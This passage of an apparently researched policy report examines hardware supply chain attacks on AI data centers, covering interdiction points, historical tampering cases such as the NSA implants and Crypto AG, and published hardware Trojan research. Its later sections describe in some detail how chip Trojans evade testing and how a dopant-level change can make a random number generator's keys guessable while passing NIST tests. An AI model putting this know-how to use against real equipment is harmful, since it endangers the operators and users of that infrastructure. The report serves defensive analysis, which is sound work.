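# Hardware supply chain attacks on AI data centers: tampering with servers, cables, cooling and power equipment before installation

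## What is a hardware supply chain attack on an AI data center?

In a hardware supply chain attack on an AI data center, someone tampers with a piece of equipment at any point between its design and its installation, so that it serves the attacker once it is in use. An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run large AI models. The biggest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, plus the network that connects them and the power and cooling systems that keep them running. The company that owns the site usually manufactures almost none of this equipment. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts cables, cooling and power systems among the targets, and lists such attacks among the techniques that defenders have neglected.

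A backdoor is a hidden, deliberate function that gives someone access or control the owner did not grant. An implant is a component or piece of code that someone secretly adds to a finished or partly finished device. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, usually with a trigger (the condition that switches it on) and a payload (what it then does). Interdiction means intercepting a shipment, altering the goods and sending them on to the buyer. One operation can combine several of these. For example, an attacker can use interdiction to add an implant that provides a backdoor.

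### One server, from design to installation

The most valuable part of an AI server is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of those. Its engineers describe the circuits in code, using design software from a few outside vendors and often circuit blocks licensed from other firms. So people at several companies can affect the design, and a change at this stage would end up in every copy of the chip.

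A foundry then prints the design onto silicon wafers; TSMC in Taiwan does this for most advanced AI chips. The foundry's engineers and the makers of the masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) have the complete layout. To add a hardware Trojan, an insider there would have to fit it among billions of transistors without breaking anything. Next, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip beside stacks of fast memory from another manufacturer, and tests the result. Workers there handle individual chips and could substitute or add a part, but they can't change the circuits inside the silicon.

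A contract manufacturer then solders the packaged chips onto a printed circuit board, along with voltage regulators, connectors and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. Much of the firmware is also installed at this stage. Firmware is low-level software that is stored in a device and runs before, or beneath, its operating system. According to Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security tools, one AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each part with its own firmware.

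An integrator fits the boards, power supplies, cooling plates and cabling into a cabinet-sized rack, updates the firmware and runs the machine under load to catch faults. Its technicians have access to a complete working system and often know which customer ordered it. Freight companies, customs officers and warehouse staff then handle the rack, sometimes for weeks if the building is behind schedule. Once contractors and the owner's technicians install and connect it, the opportunity for a supply chain attack ends, at least until the first spare part arrives.

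*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, places the opportunities for interdiction mostly late in this sequence: between production lines, during final assembly, as goods leave the maker or distributor, and in transit. It adds that an attacker can target either particular units bound for a particular customer or a whole product line. An insider near the design stage can change almost anything but has little idea which chip will go to which customer, while someone in a warehouse can read the destination on the shipping label but can't change the circuits.

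### The rest of the equipment

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide the computing side of an AI data center into four zones: computing, storage, access from outside, and management. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a further high-speed network joins the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The network depends on:

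- switches, which direct data from one machine to another
- cables, copper for short runs and optical fiber for longer ones
- optical transceivers, plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fiber link.

The building has machinery of its own:

- transformers, which bring the grid's high voltage down to levels the site can use
- uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), batteries with control electronics that carry the load for the minutes between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators
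- power distribution units (PDUs), which split the supply among racks and servers, and often let staff measure or switch individual circuits remotely
- coolant distribution units (CDUs), each a pump, heat exchanger and controller that circulate liquid through racks of AI servers.

Nearly all of this machinery contains a controller with firmware, and often a network connection for monitoring. Even a transformer, which is mostly copper and steel, may come with electronic attachments for monitoring and control. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the controllers, sensors and networks that run physical equipment. Guo and Tomlinson leave both OT and the supply chain to a companion effort.

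### Tampering, accidental flaws and dependence

Tampering is deliberate, but people often confuse it with accidental security flaws because both can give an intruder the same access. For example, either a saboteur or a careless programmer could cause a BMC to give full control to anyone who sends a malformed login. The difference is that someone knows about a planted backdoor from the day the product ships, while the maker of an accidentally flawed product has every reason to fix the flaw after learning of it.

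In practice, sabotage can be hard to distinguish from a mistake. A maintenance login that an engineer built in for testing and forgot to remove fits the definition of a backdoor, since it is hidden and deliberate, even though nobody meant harm. A state that wanted deniability could also plant a flaw that looks exactly like a bug. Finding a security flaw in a product is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless something else shows malicious intent.

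Dependence on a supplier is a different risk from tampering. A manufacturer or its government may stop deliveries of transformers or transceivers, perhaps during a crisis, and leave a site half built without altering any equipment. Stockpiles and second suppliers help with that, but not with a tampered part already in the rack. IAPS raises both risks about Chinese components, calling them a persistent source of attack risk and a chokepoint. The US National Intelligence Council also linked the two in 2021, in a passage quoted by The Daily Beast. It assessed that China's lead in supplying certain transformers, circuit breakers and inverters "creates cyber vulnerability risks." The council inferred this risk from China's market position, and the passage doesn't report any altered transformers.

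### What an attacker could want

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) to run a model once somebody has its weights. Accelerators, memory and network equipment all handle weights, so tampering with any of them could help an attacker steal the weights. Tampering with a BMC could also help if it gives the attacker control of the server.

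Frontier model weights are terabytes in size, which makes them harder to steal through a tampered part. Sending a single terabyte takes about three months at one megabit per second. At one gigabit per second it takes a little over two hours, but a flow that large is much easier to notice. An attacker might do better to have the part capture an encryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes, and move the bulk of the data some other way. RAND makes this argument about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a device's power draw or radio emissions, and it also applies to implants.

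Another aim is to corrupt the computation, so that a training run fails, wastes weeks or produces a subtly worse model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sabotage and poisoning of training runs alongside weight theft. Accelerators are the natural place to tamper with the computation. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) write that hardware Trojans in GPUs could corrupt models, insert backdoors into them or extract information. They cite an earlier academic survey but no incident, so this is best read as a claim about what is possible in principle.

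The most direct way to shut the site down is to tamper with its power or cooling equipment, since servers cannot run for long without either. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says that people overlook cooling, fire suppression and access control systems, and that whoever compromised them "could essentially shut down all those computers." Malicious firmware in servers or switches could also cause a shutdown. OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components* (2026) lists disruption, along with data theft and malware, among the fears about Chinese-made transceivers.

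A state that expects a confrontation in several years may also want access that it can leave unused until then. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are well suited to this because they run independently of the server's operating system and sit on a management network that reaches the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation calls that management layer a "blast radius multiplier" because an intruder who takes over one part of it may be able to spread across the cluster.

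### RAND's scale of attackers, and the origin of SL5

How much protection a site needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers' operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each security level can likely stop an operation at the matching capacity level, so SL3 can likely stop OC3. The last column of the table below gives one hardware measure that RAND lists for each security level.

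| Level | People and time | Budget | Who operates at this level | Hardware measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Modern devices that block malicious code |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Review of suppliers' security |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders | Security-minded hardware sourcing |
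| 4 | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | Code audit and validation of all hardware |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Only in-house or extremely reliable hardware suppliers |

The budgets cover a single operation. At the upper two levels the attacker also has state infrastructure that earlier spending built.

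Security Level 5 (SL5) has become the common label. RAND defined it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to get there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard under the same name.

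These levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their views on supply chain attacks also varied widely. Judgments were clearer at the bottom of the scale. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply chain attacks as feasible for nearly anyone, but considered hardware compromise substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access, manufacturing relationships or sustained presence. Most attackers that have all three are states.

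### Why a state would try it, and why it is hard

In a hardware supply chain attack, the victim brings the tampered equipment through its own security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that an organization with perfect internal security can still be vulnerable through the equipment it relies on, and that the firms that make, ship and assemble the equipment may not know about the tampering. They cite 2015 reporting that the US National Security Agency tampered with network devices in transit. Malicious firmware also runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software has little visibility. A state can pressure factories in its own territory and open crates at its own customs posts. Each operation also costs it less than the budgets suggest, because a service that already maintains such capabilities pays only the marginal cost of using them again, as RAND points out.

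An attacker first has to get the altered part to the right buyer, and the same model of transceiver may go to an AI company, a bank or into storage. Altering a whole product line will probably reach the target, but also thousands of other buyers, any of whom might find the change. Altering only the target's shipment avoids exposing the change to other buyers, but the attacker then has to learn of the order, reach the goods in time and reseal them convincingly.

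The tampered part then has to keep working. A board that runs hot or fails its load test may go back to the maker, where engineers take it apart. A firmware update may erase the malicious code, and a redesigned board may leave no room for the extra component.

Communication is probably the hardest step in theft, because the stolen data has to get out past firewalls and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues would also air-gap the whole SL5 network, leaving it with no connection to any outside network. Malware can still cross an air gap, and RAND cites 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to do so. Sabotage requires much less communication. A payload that stops a pump or corrupts a calculation when a preset condition is met never has to send anything, though the attacker gives up control over the timing.

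A state can also use other methods. RAND counted 38 routes to a company's model weights, including bribery and extortion, and participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran treated human intelligence, which means recruiting people or drawing information out of them, as the top concern. But that workshop was about research ideas, which an employee can memorize. Model weights can take up terabytes, far too much to memorize, so tampered hardware is more useful for stealing them, compared with human intelligence, than the workshop's ranking suggests.

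## Has computing equipment been tampered with before delivery?

For more than fifty years, intelligence agencies have tampered with equipment before it reached the buyer. The best-documented operations are American, German, Israeli and Soviet. The evidence of Chinese tampering is much weaker, although China causes most of the current concern. None of the documented cases involved an AI data center, but several involved the same kinds of servers and network devices that AI data centers buy.

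### Shipments opened in transit

In June 2010 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) described on an internal news site how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to targets abroad. Staff took the devices to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" that would later contact the agency, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in 2014 with his book *No Place to Hide*, using files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had taken. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco-branded box and fitting an implant at a "load station", according to the caption.

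One success in the article involved the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) reports that the NSA knew the company had ordered devices for its internet backbone and put implants in them during shipping. Several months after delivery, one of the implants connected back to the NSA. The agency found that the device also gave it unexpected access to the national mobile network, and began collecting records of whom subscribers called, when, and where they were.

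A 2013 NSA slide describes a second operation. The target was building a network for classified internet phone calls and had ordered the equipment from a manufacturer in China. The NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and added its beacons there. According to the slide, the NSA relied on detailed knowledge of how the target bought its hardware, which suggests that a buyer's purchasing records are worth protecting too.

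The implants had already become public in December 2013, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published about fifty pages of an internal NSA catalogue, mostly dated 2008. The catalogue offered implants to the agency's own operators, with a description, a status and a price for each, ranging from nothing to $250,000. It included products for Dell and HP servers, Cisco and Juniper firewalls, and Huawei routers. Many were malicious firmware, while others were physical parts, such as altered USB connectors with a radio inside. Several entries list interdiction as a way to install the product.

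The NSA hasn't publicly acknowledged particular operations, but there is little reason to doubt these documents. John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, responded to the photographs by asking President Obama to restrain the agency. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released attack code for firewalls. The release included an implant with the same code name as one in the catalogue, and Cisco's engineers confirmed that some of the code worked against their products. The documents don't show how many shipments the agency altered or whether it still does this.

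In the 2010 article, an NSA employee called interdiction operations some of the most productive in the agency's hacking unit, because they place access inside well-defended networks in advance. A 2007 presentation gives "isolated or complex networks" as the reason to use them, and a well-protected AI cluster would be both isolated and complex. But The Intercept judged that supply chain operations seem rare compared with ordinary hacking by email and over the internet, which costs less and usually works.

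There is weaker evidence that other intelligence services have done similar things. According to a page on Intellipedia, the internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies, France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could read everything that passed through them. The page attributes this to a cooperative source with indirect access, so the claim is second-hand. According to the same page, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had several front companies that it would use to gain access to computer components. The Americans had learned this from official exchanges with another service, but the page gives no target or result.

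In an older case, the victim recovered the implants, which were Soviet. In 1984 the NSA shipped office equipment home from the US embassy in Moscow, X-rayed it, and eventually found sixteen listening devices inside IBM electric typewriters. The devices recorded what the typist wrote and sent it out by radio. The agency's declassified history describes them in detail. Soviet officials probably installed them while the typewriters were in transit or in customs. Typewriters aren't computers, but these were ordinary commercial products, and staff used them for years without noticing the implants.

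### Suppliers that intelligence services controlled

An intelligence agency that controls a supplier can tamper with equipment without intercepting shipments. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, for about $5.75 million. More than 120 countries bought its products. The company sold secure machines to some customers, but sold others machines whose encryption the US National Security Agency had helped weaken so that the CIA and BND could read their messages. The BND left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

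The Crypto AG operation is unusually well confirmed for a secret one. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported the full story in 2020, drawing on a CIA internal history and German recollections. Neither the CIA nor German intelligence disputed the documents' authenticity. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

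The operation also gives some idea of how long such a secret can last. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. The *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of the rigging in 1995, but the records did not come out for another 25 years. Customers could not have found the weakness by comparing two rigged machines, because it was part of the design and both machines had it.

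Israel used a supplier it controlled to attack Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to the group's members exploded within minutes of each other, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead over the two days, including children, and about 3,000 wounded. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under license. In November 2024, a spokesman for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the operation.

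Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its phones. Reuters reported that it put some of the pagers through airport-style scanners, but the hidden explosives did not set off an alarm. Hezbollah could hardly order from a manufacturer's official sales office, which made it easier to steer towards a false supplier. A company that buys servers directly from a large manufacturer is much harder to steer, but the risk rises when parts run short and its purchasing department turns to brokers it has never used.

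### Bloomberg and the Supermicro boards

The most famous allegation is still unproven. On October 4, 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published "The Big Hack", a story about Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose, California, whose motherboards came largely from contractors in China. According to Bloomberg, operatives of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had arranged for factories there to add a chip the size of a grain of rice to some of the boards. The chip reportedly connected to the board's BMC and, in Fortune's (2018) summary of the claim, let spies alter the server's operating system and control it remotely.

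According to Bloomberg, Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, which used Supermicro servers, when an outside security firm examined the servers and found the chips. It said Amazon told the authorities, and a secret investigation followed that was still open three years later. Apple supposedly found the same chips in 2015 and removed its Supermicro servers. Computer Weekly highlighted Bloomberg's claim that Amazon also audited its own machines and found more chips in a Beijing data center, which Bloomberg hinted was one reason for the data center's sale in 2016. Bloomberg counted nearly 30 affected companies and reported that Supermicro servers were used in Defense Department data centers and the CIA's drone operations.

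Bloomberg based its report on more than 100 interviews over a year and on 17 unnamed sources, six of them current or former senior national security officials. It did not produce a chip or publish any laboratory reports or government documents as evidence.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually specific denials the same day. Apple (2018) stated that it had "never found malicious chips" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such a thing, and was under no gag order. It also said that the part of its business at issue had about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not the 7,000 Bloomberg reported. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the matter with an infected driver (a small piece of software) that it had found on a single Supermicro server in a lab in 2016 and judged accidental. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, denied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s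 Erroneous Article* that it had ever found modified hardware or malicious chips in Elemental's systems or its own, or had taken part in any government investigation. Supermicro stated that no customer or agency had ever told it of such a chip.

On October 6, the US Department of Homeland Security said it was aware of the media reports but had no reason at that time to doubt the companies, according to *DHS Releases Statement on Bloomberg Report on Alleged Server Hacking Incident* (Petersen, 2018). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position. Having no reason to doubt the companies is weaker than finding that nothing happened, because it doesn't show that anybody checked. Later official remarks went a little further. Supermicro's own press release (2021) quotes the Homeland Security secretary as having no evidence to support the article, the director of national intelligence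 as having seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA as "befuddled".

The denials don't prove that the allegation was false, but they are much stronger evidence than routine public relations. Those who issued them may have been uninformed, since a counterintelligence investigation might be known to only a few people at a company, and Bloomberg wrote that Apple had kept the details closely held even internally. But Apple had been asking its own teams about the allegation for a year before publication. A listed company also takes on serious legal risk if it invents a detailed denial when it could have declined to comment.

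Some of the sources for Bloomberg's story had doubts about it. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted by name in the story, said afterwards that he had described to the reporter how such an implant might work in theory, and was uneasy when the story presented the same ideas as what had happened. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, told The Intercept that an attack as described "would have worked", but crudely dismissed the story.

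#### The audit

Supermicro then paid for an outside review. A person familiar with the review named the investigators as Nardello & Co., according to Menn (2018), *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*. In a letter to customers, reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Supermicro CEO Letter and 3rd Party Investigation Find No Hardware Hack*, Supermicro said the investigators had found "absolutely no evidence" of malicious hardware. The investigators had tested a representative sample, including the type of board Bloomberg had pictured, boards bought by companies named in its article, and newer boards.

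The letter gives no sample size. If one board in a thousand had carried the chip, a test of a hundred random boards would have missed it about nine times in ten. Readers of ServeTheHome immediately raised a similar objection. Bloomberg had described boards meant for particular customers, and a general sample might contain none of them. The audit partly answers this because it included boards bought by the named companies. It is decent evidence against widespread tampering, but weak against a small batch aimed at another customer.

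#### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg returned to the subject on February 12, 2021, with the same reporters, and described three separate incidents. It reported that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of servers sending data to China because of malicious code in the chips that start the machine. In 2014, according to the report, Intel suffered a breach through malware from a Supermicro update site. Bloomberg also reported that the FBI had warned companies about an extra chip on Supermicro boards. Only the last incident involves added hardware. Malicious startup code is firmware, and Intel's malware came through a download after delivery. In its reply, Supermicro acknowledged that an Intel employee had raised a question, which Supermicro couldn't verify, and said it had since retired the old update site.

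Fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Supermicro had been under federal scrutiny for years. Five of them described an FBI investigation that began around 2012 and used warrants from a secret court to monitor a small group of employees. According to the data center trade publication DCD, the theory was that China had infiltrated Supermicro or a contractor, and nobody accused the company itself of wrongdoing. Bloomberg also reported that officials had left many suspect servers in place to avoid alerting the attackers.

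The follow-up did have named sources. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips when his employer was considering a bid for Air Force work. He said the chip was "architected onto the final device", but he hadn't seen it himself. Bloomberg agreed not to publish when the briefing took place or where he worked at the time.

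Security experts disagreed about the new material. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had rejected the 2018 story because he thought somebody would have published a photograph of the chip by then and because easier methods existed. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." He added in the comments that he knew independently that the Defense Department took the threat seriously and was funding research on it, but that is evidence of the department's concern and not much evidence about these boards. Weaver replied under the same post that he would believe nothing further from these reporters until another outlet confirmed it. Another commenter suspected that an account of malicious code on a chip had been distorted in retelling into one of a malicious chip.

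Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noted that Bloomberg's follow-up did not renew its claims about Apple and Amazon and mentioned the companies only because they had asked for a retraction. He also quoted Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas, who objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" for a story of this size. According to Supermicro, the NSA said it could not confirm that the incident or the response to it had occurred.

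There probably was an investigation of Supermicro, since so many former officials described one. But investigations often find nothing, and Bloomberg couldn't establish how this one ended. I think the Apple and Amazon claims have very little credibility, and the claim that a chip was added to a few government-bound boards is somewhat more credible. Nobody has publicly produced a chip to support any of these claims.

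### What US agencies believed about China

The Snowden files record what US agencies told one another about China between 2007 and 2013, though they don't bear on Bloomberg's specific claims. The most authoritative item that The Intercept published is a 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, which represents the joint view of all the agencies. The agencies judged that China was conducting "insider access, close access, remote access, and probably supply chain operations". The "probably" applies only to the supply chain. They acknowledged considerable uncertainty, because victims seldom reported incidents and the agencies lacked the technology to detect tampering reliably.

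A 2012 Intellipedia page on the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, mentions malicious versions from both the PLA and a Russian group. It also lists BIOS versions based on the products of two large suppliers, AMI and Award, as "currently compromised". The Intercept cautioned that "compromised" might only mean that US spies knew of flaws in these versions. The most alarming reading is that China had corrupted startup code at the source for a large share of the world's computers, but the footnote leads to a report about a probable PLA contractor that was hacking infrastructure networks in Taiwan. Both suppliers replied that the material concerned old products and that newer firmware has better protection.

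The PLA very likely had BIOS malware by 2012, but the published pages don't show whether anyone ever installed it before delivery. The NSA also broke into the internal communications of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to look for links to the PLA. Press reports on that operation cited no evidence of such links.

### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Counterfeit equipment has reached buyers without being noticed at first. In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco network switches, which an IT company had discovered only when a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had bypassed the checks meant to confirm that Cisco's software is running on Cisco's hardware, in one case through a previously unreported flaw. F-Secure looked for a backdoor but found none, and concluded that the motive was probably money.

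Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold such equipment on a much larger scale. According to the US Department of Justice, he imported tens of thousands of counterfeit Cisco devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them through at least 19 companies and about two dozen Amazon and eBay storefronts. Many were older or discarded products that counterfeiters had modified to look new. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, but he continued until his arrest in 2022. The devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military, including systems that supported fighter aircraft. In 2024, a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

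Neither case has been shown to involve espionage. But a spy could have used the same route to place an altered switch, and Aksoy's customers kept his products running in sensitive systems for years. Many buyers noticed his fakes because they tended to fail, but an intelligence service would take more care over quality. The route is a poor way to reach one chosen target, though, since the seller can't easily control who orders.

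### Anthropic's sentence about backdoors

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on electricity for AI. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* quotes it as warning of "'backdoors' periodically identified in energy components produced in China". Anthropic's warning covered only energy components, but The Daily Beast then restated it as a claim about Chinese products in the AI supply chain, which a reader could easily take to include servers and chips.

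The sentence doesn't specify the product, the manufacturer, the date or who found the backdoors. The closest public match, inferred from timing and wording, is a Reuters report from two months earlier about undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), the announcement of the report, argues for faster permits, loans for domestic manufacturers and reserves of grid components. The report was a policy paper that included a sentence about security, and Anthropic wasn't presenting its own investigation. The sentence therefore can't count as a separate case from whatever reports it was based on, and it isn't evidence about computing equipment.

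### Has anyone confirmed a hidden implant?

The NSA's own staff described putting implants into commercial network devices and photographed the work, so the doubters' common claim that nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware is not literally true. However, no investigator has publicly produced a commercial server with a malicious chip added before delivery and let others examine it.

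In 2015 the security company Kaspersky Lab disclosed malicious code, from a group it called Equation, that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives. Kaspersky found it on computers already in use, so intruders could have installed it long after delivery. Trammell Hudson, a researcher who had found firmware flaws in Apple's laptops, told The Intercept that the shortage of known cases was "very puzzling". He suggested that either the industry is bad at detecting these attacks or attackers save them for very selective operations.

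How much the lack of a specimen means depends on how many machines the attacker altered. Suppose, for illustration, that each altered board has a one in a thousand chance of reaching somebody who examines it closely and publishes the result. The chance that nobody finds one is then about 1 in 20,000 if 10,000 boards were altered, and 98 percent if 20 were. The lack of a specimen is therefore strong evidence against mass tampering with a popular server, especially one that people resell and take apart, but almost no evidence against a single altered shipment. It is also weak evidence against changes inside a chip, which few people have the equipment to look for, and against a deliberate weakness that passes for a bug.

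In the table, a claim is "confirmed" if the operator's own records, the operator's admission or an examination of the equipment establishes the central fact. A "credibly reported" claim has the support of a serious source, but outsiders can't check it. A "disputed" claim has sources on both sides, and an "unsupported" claim has no identified evidence.

| Case | What the claim rests on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
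| NSA interdiction of network devices | Internal documents and photographs | Confirmed |
| NSA implant catalogue | Leaked catalogue; partial match with code released in 2016 | Confirmed that the tools existed; most uses unknown |
| Soviet implants in typewriters | Recovered devices; declassified NSA history | Confirmed |
| Crypto AG | CIA history; Swiss parliamentary inquiry | Confirmed |
| Hezbollah's pagers | The explosions; Israeli acknowledgment | Confirmed |
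| French equipment in Senegal | Indirect source cited on Intellipedia | Credibly reported |
| BND front companies | Liaison exchange cited on Intellipedia | Credibly reported; no known result |
| PLA malware for the BIOS | Intellipedia pages | Credibly reported; installation before delivery unproven |
| Chips in Apple's and Amazon's servers | Unnamed sources; detailed denials | Disputed, and unlikely |
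| Added chips on other Supermicro boards | Former officials and second-hand briefings | Disputed |
| Counterfeit Cisco equipment | F-Secure's teardown; Aksoy's conviction | Confirmed as fraud; no known espionage |
| Backdoors in Chinese computing equipment, as attributed to Anthropic | A restatement of a sentence about energy components | Unsupported |

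## How could a server be altered before it arrives?

An attacker can alter a server's chips, circuit board, or firmware. Chips are the hardest to alter and firmware is the easiest. There is no public example of a tampered AI server to study, so the evidence comes from attacks that researchers built themselves and from accidental flaws that give an intruder the same control as a planted backdoor.

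### Inside a chip

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which responds to something rare, such as a particular sequence of bytes, and a payload, which might then switch off a security check. Manufacturers test their chips before shipping them and would often detect a Trojan that was always active, so an attacker needs a good trigger, which will probably keep the Trojan hidden during testing. King, Tucek and colleagues calculate in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* that a fairly ordinary processor has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states, and no test can cover more than a tiny share of them.

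In 2008, researchers built what they described as the first malicious hardware that could support many different attacks. They added circuits to the openly published source code of a small processor, the Leon3. They didn't need a factory because they ran the design on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The altered processor ran Linux as an ordinary one would.

One version of the attack added 959 logic gates (the basic switching elements of a chip) to a processor that had about 1.8 million. When a secret sequence of bytes passed through the processor, it stopped preventing ordinary programs from accessing the operating system's memory. An unprivileged program could then give itself administrator privileges.

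Another version added 1,341 gates and gave the processor a hidden mode, in which it ran the attacker's instructions from a reserved part of its cache, hidden from the operating system. The attacker loaded these instructions by sending the machine a junk network packet. The machine had to read the packet before discarding it, and reading it was enough to load the instructions. The attacker could then log in to any account with a password of their choice. King and colleagues also wrote a program for the hidden mode that collected other people's passwords, but tested it only in simulation.

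The hidden mode slowed normal programs by taking cache away from them. Benchmark programs ran 13 percent slower on average when it stayed on throughout, which an owner might notice. When the attacker used it only long enough to log in and steal the password file, they ran 1.34 percent slower. Nearly all of that slowdown came from the theft, since logging in with a legitimate password and stealing the same file slowed them by 1.32 percent.

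The extra gates let the attacker load an attack later, so an insider at the design stage doesn't have to choose the target or method until the chip is in use. But the insider has to get the change past colleagues who can read the same source code. The change for the hidden mode was 117 lines long.

#### Changes at the foundry

A foundry works from the finished layout rather than the source code, so an insider there would need another method. Becker (2013) proposed one that adds no gates or wires. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to a transistor's silicon, and the type of dopant determines how each region conducts. Swapping the type in the right places leaves the transistor permanently on or off, while the wiring above it looks the same.

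Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys. This one keeps two secret 128-bit numbers, a key K and a counter c, and produces each output r by encrypting c under K with AES, a standard cipher:

r = AES(K, c)

Someone who knows neither K nor c has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing r. The Trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values that only the attacker knows. That leaves 2ⁿ possible values for r. If n is 32, there are about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes.

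The outputs still look random because AES scrambles its input thoroughly. With n at 32, they passed the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute. The generator also tests itself whenever it starts by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. The attacker gets around this by searching in simulation for frozen values that produce the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries.

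Altering a chip's random number generator so that encryption keys are easy to guess might be the most useful of the published chip attacks for stealing model weights. The attacker only needs a copy of the encrypted weights, and the altered chip never has to send anything. However, operating systems such as Linux mix several sources of randomness when they make keys, so one bad generator may not be enough.

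Becker and colleagues also altered part of an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the secret key to anyone who knew what pattern to look for. The change did not make the circuit more vulnerable to the usual attacks that read secrets from power consumption. To use this Trojan, however, an attacker has to measure power consumption precisely from close to the chip, which is hard to do inside a guarded data center.

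They developed both designs as chip layouts and tested them in simulation. They also claimed that microscopes would almost certainly miss the changes. But for *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues built a chip on the same principle and could see the altered regions.

#### A Trojan in manufactured silicon

Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a malicious processor manufactured for *A2* (2016). Its trigger used a capacitor, which stores a tiny electric charge. They wanted a trigger small enough to fit into the gaps in every chip layout, but as hard to set off by accident as a digital counter.

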